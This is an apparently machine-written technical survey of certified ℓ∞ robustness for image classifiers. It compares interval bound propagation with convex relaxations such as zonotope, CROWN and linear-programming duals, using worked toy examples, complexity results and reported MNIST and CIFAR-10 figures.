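# Tightness and scalability in certified ℓ∞ robustness: interval bound propagation and convex relaxations

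## What certification in an ℓ∞ ball asks, and how bounds are computed

A classifier is certifiably robust at an input when there is a proof that no change to that input within a stated distance can alter the classifier's answer. Research on certification grew out of the discovery of adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, often too slight for a person to see, that make a neural network assign the wrong label. Training a network against known attacks gives some protection, but stronger attacks may still succeed. A certificate covers every change within the stated distance, including those that no known attack finds.

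The proof depends on bounds on the network's outputs. Tight bounds, which are close to the true extreme values, take a great deal of computation, while loose ones take little but are often too weak to prove anything. Training networks with tighter bounds has mostly not led to more certificates, although one would expect it to. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best results still come from methods built on interval bound propagation (IBP), whose bounds are about the loosest in use and take about the least computation.

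### The classifier, the ball and the margin

These networks alternate affine and ReLU layers. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b; convolutions are a special case. A ReLU layer applies ReLU(h) = max(0, h) to each entry separately, replacing negative values with zero. The last affine layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

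Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all inputs in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, so every pixel can change independently of the others. On MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, researchers usually take ε between 0.1 and 0.4. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual values are 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

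For an image with a known label, the margin over another class is the true class's logit minus the other class's logit. The network classifies the whole ball correctly if every margin stays positive throughout it. Certification therefore involves the minimum of each margin over the ball, which means nine minima when there are ten classes, and a positive lower bound on each minimum is enough. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) introduced the term "adversarial polytope" for the set of outputs that the network can produce from the ball. For a network with several layers, this set is not convex, which causes most of the difficulty in computing the minima.

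A certificate applies to one image and one radius, so researchers evaluate a whole network by computing percentages over a test set. Standard accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images proved to be both correctly classified and robust, and verified error is 100% minus certified accuracy.

### Why an attack is not a proof

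Checking every image in the ball is infeasible. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that even two permitted values per pixel give 2^784 images.

The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point in the ball, moves in the direction that most increases the classification loss, brings the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats, often from several random starts. If PGD finds a misclassified input, the network is not robust there, but failing to find one doesn't prove robustness, because the loss has many local peaks and PGD may stop at the wrong one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A small convolutional network still classified a digit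 as an eight after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

The error rate under PGD is a lower bound on the true worst-case error, and verified error is an upper bound. The two can be far apart. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional MNIST network on PGD-perturbed digits at ε = 0.3. The network withstood PGD on 91.0% of test images, but the best of the five bounding methods they tried certified only 11.9%. Neither result shows whether a harmful perturbation exists for the 79% of images that withstood PGD but were not certified by that method.

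### What an exact answer costs

ReLUs make the true minimum of a margin hard to compute. For a fixed pattern of which units are on (positive input) and which are off, the network is a single affine function on the inputs that produce that pattern, and a linear program can find the minimum there in polynomial time. Many units stay on or stay off throughout the ball. The rest are unstable, meaning that their input bounds lie on both sides of zero. With k unstable units, there may be as many as 2^k patterns to consider.

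No known method avoids this growth in the worst case, and there is good reason to think that none will. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region produces an output in another given region. Katz and colleagues had published this result in 2017, but both halves of their proof had gaps. To show that the problem is in NP, they guessed an input and checked it, without showing that a suitable input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off, which takes one bit per unit, and solve the rest with a linear program. The 2017 hardness proof used a small sub-network meant to force inputs to be nearly 0 or nearly 1, but it allowed every value between 0 and 1.

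The repaired hardness proof is short enough to follow here, and it needs only one hidden layer. Take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, made of clauses that each join three literals (a variable or its negation) by "or". Give the network one input xᵢ in [0, 1] per variable. For each variable, let the output include

ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½),

which equals the distance from xᵢ to ½ and so reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. For each clause, subtract ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up the clause's three literals, with 1 − xᵢ standing for "not xᵢ". At inputs of 0 and 1 that term vanishes exactly when the clause is true. The output can therefore reach n/2 if and only if some assignment satisfies every clause, and deciding that is the classic NP-complete problem 3-SAT. The input region is itself an ℓ∞ ball, of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½. Compare the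 output with a second logit fixed at n/2, and a proof that the margin is positive everywhere in the ball is a proof that the formula has no solution. Certification is the complement of the reachability question, and no polynomial-time method can solve either unless P = NP.

This applies to the worst case, and complete verifiers, which decide robustness exactly if given enough time, do work on some networks. One kind uses a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver, with a zero-or-one variable for the state of each unstable ReLU. Another uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen unit is on and one where it is off, and quickly computes a bound for each. It then drops the cases already proved safe and splits the others further. With either method, the number of unstable units largely determines the running time, so two networks of equal size may differ greatly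 in how hard they are to verify.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that Reluplex, an early solver by Katz and colleagues (2017), could take several hours on one example for a network with 300 neurons. Researchers who want exact figures for a full test set therefore set a time limit. Gowal and colleagues allowed a MIP solver ten minutes per image, then tried a linear program, and counted the image as vulnerable if both failed. On small MNIST networks trained to be verifiable, 3 of 10,000 images ran out of time at ε = 0.1 and 58 at ε = 0.3, too few to matter. Other networks are harder to verify. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues still describe hard instances as often infeasible within a reasonable computational budget.

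### Sound bounds, and training on them

An incomplete method is sound but not exact. It encloses the adversarial polytope in a larger, simpler region and minimises each margin over that region. If the minimum is positive, the true minimum is positive too. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the point that attains it may lie outside the polytope, where no allowed input can reach. The method therefore never certifies an unsafe image, but it fails to certify some safe ones, and more of them as the enclosure gets looser.

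To be sound in practice, a verifier must also account for rounding, because the proofs assume exact real numbers while computers round them. Singh and colleagues criticised both Reluplex and Fast-Lin, an early fast bounding method, for ignoring rounding, and built their own verifier to account for it.

Bounds can also be used in robust training, which seeks network parameters that minimise the expected worst-case loss over the ball. Computing this worst-case loss is as hard as computing an exact certificate, so training methods use a substitute. Adversarial training uses the loss at the input that PGD finds, which is at most the true worst-case loss, while certified training uses an upper bound. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, falls as any margin rises, so replacing every margin with a sound lower bound gives an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball. Minimising this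 upper bound favours networks that the bounding method can certify on more inputs. The choice of bound therefore affects both which network the training produces and how many certificates the finished network receives.

### Interval bound propagation

IBP keeps two numbers for each unit, a lower bound and an upper bound, and carries them forward one layer at a time. For an affine layer the convenient form is a centre and a radius. If the incoming bounds have centre μ and radius r, the outgoing ones have

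centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The absolute values arise because the worst case moves each input in whichever direction raises (or lowers) the output, and a negative weight merely reverses the direction. A ReLU never decreases, so its bounds are ReLU applied to both ends of the interval. The same holds for any other increasing activation function.

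At the first affine layer, these bounds are exact for each individual unit. After that, IBP treats the units of a layer as if each could vary independently within its interval. It encloses the adversarial polytope in an axis-aligned box, which is why the method is also called the Box domain. In practice, the units of a layer all depend on the same pixels, and most corners of the box correspond to no image.

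### Relaxing a single ReLU

The alternatives bound units with linear expressions instead of constants, which preserves information about how the units depend on one another. The bounds then lose no precision at affine layers or at stable ReLUs, which are either the identity or zero. All the loss occurs at unstable ReLUs, because no single line can match the bend in the ReLU's graph at zero.

Let an unstable ReLU have input h between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and output z. The smallest convex region that contains its graph is a triangle, described by three inequalities:

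- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ h
- z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

The last is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. Wong and Kolter replace every unstable ReLU with its triangle, which makes the minimisation of a margin a linear program, and a positive optimum for every wrong class is a certificate. The program has a variable for every activation in the network, and they regard solving one for each image and each wrong class as impractical. (They train instead on a cheaper bound taken from the program's dual.)

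Methods that need less computation keep one line above the graph and one below. They express a bound on any unit in terms of the layer before, substitute the bounds for that layer, and continue back to the pixels, where the ball gives the final numerical bound. In an upper bound, a unit with a positive coefficient is replaced by its upper line and a unit with a negative coefficient by its lower line. In a lower bound, the choices are reversed. If both of the triangle's lower lines were kept, each substitution would double the number of candidate bounds for every unit involved. Singh and colleagues keep only one to avoid this exponential growth.

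The methods agree on the upper line and differ in the lower. The zonotope relaxation draws it parallel to the upper one, through the origin:

λh ≤ z ≤ λh − λl, with λ = u/(u − l).

Jovanović and colleagues observe that several methods published by different groups, including DeepZ, Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's dual bound (CAP), give this same result. CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the lower line z ≥ h when u > |l| and z ≥ 0 when u < |l|, whichever leaves less area between the line and the graph. DeepPoly, the verifier of Singh and colleagues, follows the same rule. The two differ only when u = |l|, where the CROWN paper uses slope 1 and DeepPoly uses slope 0.

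Choosing the lower line freely helps noticeably on networks that were not trained for certification. Zhang and colleagues measured tightness by the largest radius each method could certify, averaged over 100 test images. For an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 units, the ℓ∞ radius rose 21%, from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100 with CROWN, while the time per image rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 26%. CROWN's MNIST radius is still a thirtieth of the 0.3 that later work aims for, and better lines alone could not close that gap.

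### Four bounds on one small network

Singh and colleagues use a toy network whose first half is small enough to bound by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂).

The true range of y is [0, 2]. Neither term can be negative, and both are zero when x₁ = −1, so the minimum is 0. Because y is a sum of convex functions, it is convex and takes its maximum at a corner of the square. Its value is 2 at the two corners with x₁ = 1 and 0 at the other two, so the maximum is 2.

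*IBP.* The input has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so every entry of |W| is 1, and h₁ and h₂ each have centre 0 and radius 2, which gives the interval [−2, 2]. After the ReLU each interval is [0, 2], so the interval for the sum is [0, 4]. The sum could reach 4 only if h₁ and h₂ both equalled 2, which requires x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 at the same time. The variable x₂ cancels in h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, but IBP cannot use this because its intervals do not record how h₁ and h₂ depend on x₂.

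*Zonotope.* With l = −2 and u = 2 the slope λ is ½, so each ReLU lies between h/2 and h/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

(h₁ + h₂)/2 ≤ y ≤ (h₁ + h₂)/2 + 2.

Substituting the inputs cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ ≤ y ≤ x₁ + 2, so the range is [−1, 3]. Jovanović and colleagues work through the same calculation.

*CROWN.* Here u equals |l|, so the bounds depend on the lower slope chosen for ties. DeepPoly uses slope 0, so the lower line is z ≥ 0 and the upper line is unchanged. This gives 0 ≤ y ≤ x₁ + 2, and the range is [0, 3]. The CROWN paper uses slope 1, which would make the lower bound h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ and the range [−2, 3].

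The *triangle linear program* has both lower lines available, so its minimum is 0. Its maximum is 3, reached for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where both ReLUs receive 1 and should return 1, but the triangle lets each return 1.5.

| Method | Bounds on each ReLU output z | Range found for y | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | z = max(0, h) | [0, 2] | 2 |
| IBP | 0 ≤ z ≤ 2 | [0, 4] | 4 |
| Zonotope | h/2 ≤ z ≤ h/2 + 1 | [−1, 3] | 4 |
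| CROWN, lower slope 0 | 0 ≤ z ≤ h/2 + 1 | [0, 3] | 3 |
| Triangle linear program | z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ h/2 + 1 | [0, 3] | 3 |

In this example, the zonotope relaxation gives a tighter upper bound than interval bound propagation but a looser lower bound, so neither range contains the other. The two ranges have the same width. Most people in the field would still call the zonotope relaxation the tighter method, and it certifies far more images on ordinary networks. Both ranges are sound, so intersecting them gives a sound range of [0, 3] with little extra computation.

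The looseness of interval bounds also depends on how the next layer combines its inputs. For the difference ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) instead of the sum, IBP returns [−2, 2]. This is the exact range, since x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives 2 and x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 gives −2. The next layer's weights determine whether the bound is attained at a corner of the box that no input can reach. Training sets these weights, so it may produce a network whose interval bounds are tight.

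The second half of the toy network turns these ranges into certificates. Let d be the difference just mentioned. The two logits are A = ReLU(y) + ReLU(d) + 1 and B = ReLU(d), so the margin A − B equals ReLU(y) + 1, which is at least 1. Bounding each logit separately doesn't prove that the margin is positive. Back-substitution with DeepPoly's lines puts A in [1, 5.5] and B in [0, 2], which guarantees only a margin of at least −1. Bounding the margin directly lets ReLU(d) cancel and gives [1, 4], a certificate. With plain intervals, the same step raises the lower bound on the margin from −1 to 1. Gowal and colleagues build this step into IBP by merging the last affine layer with the subtraction of logits.

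The zonotope relaxation also certifies this network, but with a weaker bound. It places y in [−1, 3], so it treats the second ReLU as unstable, with a slope of ¾, and gives a margin of at least ¼. If the constant in A is changed from 1 to ½, the network remains robust and intervals still certify it, with a margin of at least ½. But the zonotope bound falls to −¼, and the proof fails because the relaxation allows for the second ReLU being off, which never happens.

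A strict ranking therefore needs a proof for each pair of methods, and Jovanović and colleagues can supply one for only a few pairs. For example, hBox, a hybrid that uses intervals at unstable ReLUs and exact linear expressions everywhere else, never does worse than IBP. The triangle program is at least as tight as IBP, the zonotope relaxation or CROWN, because its region lies inside each of theirs, but only when all of them start from the same l and u for every unit. A method with cruder shapes but better intermediate bounds can be tighter than the triangle program. For the remaining pairs, "tighter" describes averages over particular networks, and it can depend on how tightness is measured.

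### What scalability means

IBP needs two matrix products per affine layer, one for the centres and one for the radii, so it takes about as much computation as classifying two images. CROWN must know l and u for each unit before it can draw any lines, so it repeats the substitution back to the input for every unit of every layer. For m layers of n units, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of m²n³ operations, while IBP takes on the order of mn². With seven layers of 1,024 units, the ratio is in the thousands, ignoring constant factors. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies this back-substitution as the main bottleneck of DeepPoly, even though it is a greedy shortcut for solving linear programs.

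Still, polynomial running time is a large improvement over the exact solvers. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. DeepZ, a zonotope-based verifier introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), handled a network with 88,500 hidden units in an average of 133 seconds per image. That is tolerable for checking a finished network, but training has to compute the bound for every image in every pass over the data. At 133 seconds each, one pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about three months.

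Memory is the less obvious constraint. IBP stores two numbers per unit. A linear bound in terms of the input stores one coefficient per input value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For a layer of 1,000 units, the lower bounds alone require about three million coefficients, compared with 2,000 numbers for IBP. These figures are for one image, and training uses batches of dozens or hundreds.

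Gowal and colleagues timed four training methods on a single machine, using a small MNIST network. One pass over the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Adversarial training, which offers no robustness guarantee, took 8.5 seconds with seven PGD steps. An improved version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes, even with random projections to reduce computation.

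The most informative figure may be the size of the largest network that anyone has trained with a given bound. In the same experiments, the Wong and Kolter approach scaled only to a network with 47,000 hidden units, while IBP scaled to one with 230,000. IBP was then used to train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on photographs from the thousand-class ImageNet dataset, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. For that network, Gowal and colleagues could report verified error only from interval bounds, because a complete solver was too slow.

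## Wong and Kolter, 2017–2018: training on a linear-programming bound

The triangle relaxation turns certification into a linear program, but running a solver for every image and every wrong class at every training step is too slow. Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by using the linear program's dual, a companion problem that maximises instead of minimising. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the original minimum, so they can compute a point with a formula instead of searching for the best one. The resulting bound must still be close enough to the optimum to prove robustness.

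### The dual as a network

Write the network as hᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ and zᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ), starting from the image z₁ = x. Let c be the vector with 1 at the true class, −1 at one wrong class and 0 elsewhere, so that multiplying the logits by c gives the margin. Wong and Kolter show that a backward pass through the network produces every dual point they need. With their signs reversed, so that the quantities read like gradients, the pass goes as follows:

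1. Start at the logits with the coefficients c.
2. At an affine layer, multiply the coefficients by the transposed weight matrix.
3. At a ReLU layer, multiply a unit's coefficient by 0 if the unit stays off throughout the ball and by 1 if it stays on. If the unit is unstable, with input bounds l < 0 < u, multiply a negative coefficient by u/(u − l) and a positive one by α, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

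Backpropagation follows the same steps, except that it treats every unit as either on or off. This is why Wong and Kolter use the term "dual network".

Let a be the vector of coefficients that arrives at the pixels. The margin is then at least

a·x + β − ε‖a‖₁ − Σ |l|·|g|.

Here β is the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the coefficient that reaches it, and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a. The first two terms give the value of a linear function at the unperturbed image. Moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction lowers that value by ε‖a‖₁. The final sum runs over the unstable units whose coefficient g is negative after step 3. It accounts for the reduction in the bound from replacing each of their ReLUs with the upper edge of its triangle, which lies above the graph.

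This bound equals the optimum of the linear program if every α takes its best value. Wong and Kolter instead fix α = u/(u − l) for every unstable unit, which gives the lower line of the zonotope relaxation. The multiplier in step 3 then doesn't depend on the sign of the coefficient, so the backward pass is linear and the same matrices work for any c.

The toy network from the previous section shows how the fixed choice can loosen a bound. The network computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2. The lower bound on y starts with the coefficients (1, 1) at the two ReLUs. Both are positive, so step 3 turns them into (α, α), and the first layer's weights turn those into (2α, 0) at the inputs. With x = 0 and ε = 1, the bound is −2α. The fixed choice α = ½ gives −1, while α = 0 gives 0, which is both the linear program's optimum and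 the true minimum. For the upper bound on y, all the coefficients are negative, so α is not used and both choices give 3.

### Bounds for every hidden unit, and what they cost

The formula requires l and u for every ReLU. Interval bounds give the exact values in the first hidden layer. For later layers, Wong and Kolter apply the dual bound again, treating each hidden unit as if it were the output. The bounds on one layer determine its multipliers, which are used to compute the bounds on the next layer. Because the pass is linear, the algorithm can keep running products of weights and multipliers and extend them one layer at a time.

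These products take a lot of computation. The term ‖a‖₁ adds absolute values, so the algorithm needs each pixel's coefficient separately for every hidden unit. It computes them by passing an identity matrix through the network, which amounts to one forward pass per input value, or 784 passes for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The final sum takes one more pass for every unstable unit, starting from that unit's layer.

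In a convolutional network with n hidden units, the time for one pass grows roughly in proportion to n. The number of unstable units can also grow in proportion to n, so the total time per image can grow with n². Wong and Kolter call this step "admittedly the poorest-scaling aspect of our approach" and consider it completely infeasible for ImageNet-sized images.

A trained network may have few unstable units. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports an average of 121 unstable units out of 4,804 in a small MNIST network trained with this method at ε = 0.1. One image still takes about 900 passes, mostly because of the input dimension.

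### The robust loss and the first results

For training, Wong and Kolter compute a lower bound on the margin over each wrong class and use the negated bounds in the loss in place of the logits, with 0 for the true class. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Every step is differentiable, including the computation of l and u, so ordinary gradient descent can minimise the bound. Training at ε = 0.1 failed to converge from some random initial weights. Starting at ε = 0.05 and raising it in even steps over the first half of training fixed every case of this they had seen.

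Wong and Kolter's main experiment used MNIST at ε = 0.1 and a network with two convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer. After 100 passes over the data, the network misclassified 1.80% of unperturbed test images and 4.11% under a PGD attack, and its verified error was 5.82%. Training took about five hours on one graphics card, by their estimate 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. They also report results on Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), HAR (smartphone sensor readings labelled by activity) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

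| Dataset | ε | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, certified training | PGD error, certified training | Verified error, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

On all four datasets, the certified network makes more mistakes on unperturbed inputs than the ordinarily trained one, and on Fashion-MNIST the test error more than doubles. In return, it has guarantees that ordinary training does not provide, since the same bound gives ordinarily trained networks a verified error of 100% on the three image datasets and 81.56% on HAR. For a typical MNIST digit that the network classifies correctly, the bound can certify a radius of up to about 0.007 after ordinary training and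 0.1 after certified training.

### How tight the bound is after training

The bound can be loose because the triangles are larger than the ReLU graphs and because the fixed α may miss the linear program's optimum. Wong and Kolter measured the effect of fixing α by solving the linear program exactly for MNIST images and comparing its optimum with their dual bound. The two were extremely close on the robustly trained network, but much further apart on a random network and on one with ordinary training. Fixing α therefore loosens the bound only slightly on robustly trained networks, the kind the method is meant for.

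Tjeng and colleagues showed how much the dual bound overestimates worst-case error by running a complete verifier, based on mixed-integer programming, on networks trained with that bound. For a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the true worst-case error was 4.38%, while the dual bound gave 5.82%. For the same architecture at ε = 0.3, the figures were 25.79% and 35.03%. A larger network at ε = 0.3 had a slightly lower true error, about 24.2%, but its dual bound was 41.98%, so comparing the two networks by the dual bound alone would have wrongly favored the smaller one.

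Wong and Kolter's results look more favourable on HAR, where they used a single hidden layer. The verified error stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of the error under a simple attack at every radius they tried, from 0.05 to 1. The deeper MNIST networks show that this doesn't hold with several layers, where each layer's loose bounds widen the triangles in the next.

Training on the dual bound also makes exact verification easier. Tjeng and colleagues compared the small ε = 0.1 network with one of the same architecture trained on PGD-perturbed digits. The adversarially trained network had 546 unstable units on average, and the complete verifier needed 136 seconds per image, compared with 121 units and 3.5 seconds for the network trained on the dual bound. Certified training had moved most units away from the bend in the ReLU, where the relaxation is loose and an exact solver has to branch.

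### A semidefinite bound from the same months

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) independently studied networks with one hidden layer in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. A perturbation in the ball can change a margin by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient within the ball. In a network with one hidden layer, this gradient depends on the input only through the derivatives of the hidden units. They let each derivative take any value from 0 to 1, even if no input produces that combination. The resulting maximisation resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two. They use the standard MAXCUT relaxation to a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

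This program depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution per pair of classes covers a whole test set. Each solution took about ten minutes to compute, or about eight hours for a full network. Training avoids the solver by using the dual, which requires only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network with 500 hidden units reached a test error of 4.2% and a verified error of 35%.

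The 5.82% of Wong and Kolter is far lower, but it comes from a deeper, convolutional network. For a fairer comparison, they supplied a network of the same shape as the semidefinite one, trained on their own bound, and Raghunathan and colleagues evaluated both networks with both bounds:

| Network trained on | PGD error | Verified error, semidefinite bound | Verified error, linear-programming bound |
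|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Neither bound is tighter in general, as Raghunathan and colleagues also note on theoretical grounds. Each bound certifies many images on the network trained for it and almost none on the other network. PGD fools each network on fewer than a quarter of the images, so the 99% and 93% figures mostly result from pairing a network with a bound it wasn't trained for.

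The exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues could only place the semidefinite network's true error between 14.36% and 30.81%, because an average of 298 of the 500 units were unstable and the solver timed out on many images. Later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, who had trained that network, published *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, which introduced a semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth. The new relaxation is tighter than the earlier ones and gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without regard to it.

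### The case against interval bounds

Wong and Kolter also considered the alternative that needs the least computation, which they call a naive layerwise bound and later papers call interval bound propagation. They took a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs, and computed its outputs over a ball of radius 0.05. The true range of the first output was [1.81, 1.85]. Their relaxation followed the true set of outputs closely, but the interval bound was [−11.68, 13.47], roughly 600 times as wide as the true range. They judged such bounds "not of particular use when considering robust classification".

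The cause is the lost cancellation seen in the toy network. Where units stay on, the dual bound multiplies the weight matrices of successive layers together before taking absolute values, while interval propagation takes absolute values at every layer. For 100 random weights, the sum of the absolute values is typically about eight times the size of the signed sum, and this excess compounds from layer to layer.

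The argument is sound for random networks, but it is weak evidence about networks trained on interval bounds, and Wong and Kolter report no results for such networks. Their own bound also performs badly on a network that wasn't trained with it, certifying no images on an MNIST network with ordinary training. It became useful once training had adapted the network to it. Gowal and colleagues later trained networks on interval bounds and got much better results than the random network suggested.

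### Random projections

The dual bound still required too much computation. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) first extended it to more kinds of network. They derived a separate dual for each type of layer and combined these into the dual of a whole network, much as automatic differentiation assembles a gradient. The method handles residual networks, in which skip connections carry a layer's output past the layers that follow. The dual keeps these connections but reverses their direction. The method also handles batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a layer. Batch normalisation may help training converge, but it weakens the bound by centring those inputs around zero, where the relaxation is loosest.

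They then worked to reduce the quadratic computation time. The slow step is computing sums of absolute values, such as ‖a‖₁, which can be estimated using random numbers from the Cauchy distribution. If R is a vector of independent standard Cauchy numbers, then a·R also follows a Cauchy distribution, with scale ‖a‖₁, and its median absolute value equals that scale. So the procedure draws r such vectors, computes a·R for each, and takes the median of the absolute values to estimate ‖a‖₁.

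The dual network is linear because the choice of α is fixed. Sending the r random vectors through it therefore gives a·R for every unit of a layer at once, without computing the separate entries of a. CROWN's multipliers depend on the sign of each coefficient, so its backward pass is not a single linear map.

The same method can estimate the penalty for unstable units. Only coefficients of one sign contribute to this penalty, and the positive part of a number v is (|v| + v)/2. Another Cauchy estimate gives the sum of the |v| terms, and a single pass computes the sum of the v terms exactly.

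With r fixed, usually at 50, computation grows linearly with the number of hidden units. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact computation ran out of memory at around 50,000 hidden units, while the projections handled 4.2 million in under a second. On the small MNIST network with ten projections, one pass over the data took less than a minute and used less than 700 megabytes of memory, while exact training had required hours and several gigabytes.

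The estimate does not certify robustness, because a sample median falls below the true value about half the time, and underestimating ‖a‖₁ makes the margin look larger than it is. With 50 projections, the standard error is about 22% of the true norm. Wong and colleagues therefore use the median only as a heuristic for training. Testing does not require storing gradients, which leaves enough memory to compute the exact bound, so the robust errors they report are upper bounds on the error under any attack.

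For networks too large even for that, they offer a bound that holds with high probability. They replace the median with a geometric mean, inflate the result by a safety factor, and take the largest of several such estimates. On the small MNIST network, 99% confidence that all 6,572 estimates hold would take ten sets of 200 projections, with each norm inflated by 28%. Those 2,000 projections are more than twice the 784 passes that the exact method needs for the inputs, so the probabilistic version could save computation only on much larger networks.

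The noise slightly raises the verified error. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the small network reached 4.48% with exact training and 4.99% with 50 projections. Both figures are lower than the 5.82% that Wong and Kolter had obtained with the same architecture and bound, so part of the progress came from better training settings. A larger network, trained with projections, reached 3.67%.

Training was still slow. The largest CIFAR-10 model, a residual network with 107,496 hidden units, took 1,685 seconds per pass over the data, or about 28 hours for all 60 passes. It has more than twice as many hidden units as the largest network to which Gowal and colleagues could apply the method. In their timings, the method was about thirty times slower than interval bounds.

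### Cascades and the CIFAR-10 figures

Even in larger networks, the term ε‖a‖₁ penalises large weights, and the penalty grows with ε. Wong and colleagues found that many filters in the trained networks became exactly zero, so much of the networks' capacity went unused. This may explain why, at larger radii, the large network had a higher verified error than the small one, both on MNIST at ε = 0.3 (45.66% against 43.10%) and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

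Their remedy is a cascade, a sequence of networks, each trained only on the images that earlier networks could not certify. At test time the true label is unknown, so each network's own prediction is checked in turn, and the cascade returns the first one that can be certified.

| CIFAR-10 network | Hidden units | Seconds per pass over the data | ε | Single model: verified / standard error | Cascade: verified / standard error |
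|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 48 | 2/255 | 52.75% / 38.91% | 39.35% / 39.35% |
| Large | 62,464 | 466 | 2/255 | 46.59% / 31.28% | 38.84% / 36.08% |
| Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 | 2/255 | 46.11% / 31.72% | 36.41% / 35.93% |
| Small | 6,244 | 48 | 8/255 | 79.25% / 72.24% | 71.71% / 71.71% |
| Large | 62,464 | 466 | 8/255 | 83.43% / 80.56% | 79.24% / 79.14% |
| Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 | 8/255 | 78.22% / 71.33% | 70.95% / 70.77% |

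At ε = 2/255, the cascade lowers the residual network's verified error by almost ten percentage points but raises its standard error by four. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the best cascade's verified and standard errors are both 3.13%, and this standard error is nearly three times that of the best single network.

The cascade figures are also weaker as guarantees. A certificate from one network proves that this network's answer is constant over the ball, but a perturbation can change which network in the cascade gives the answer. Suppose the input is a single number and ε = 0.1. Network 1 answers "cat" below 0.5 and "dog" above it, while network 2 always answers "dog". At 0.45, network 1 cannot certify its answer because its boundary is only 0.05 away, so the cascade returns network 2's certified "dog". An attacker can move the input to 0.35, where network 1 certifies "cat" and the cascade returns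 that instead. The certificate would be valid if all the networks in the cascade agreed on the unperturbed input, but the published procedure does not check this. The 36.41% is therefore not strictly an upper bound on the cascade's error under attack.

The abstract of the scaling paper reports the cascade's 36.4% error for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but later comparisons mostly use the single model. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) quotes errors of 46.11% at 2/255 and 78.22% at 8/255 for this method. Gowal and colleagues set cascades aside because any training method could be combined with them. Always guessing the same class gives 90% error on CIFAR-10, so at 8/255 the best single network trained on the dual bound improved on that by less than twelve percentage points.

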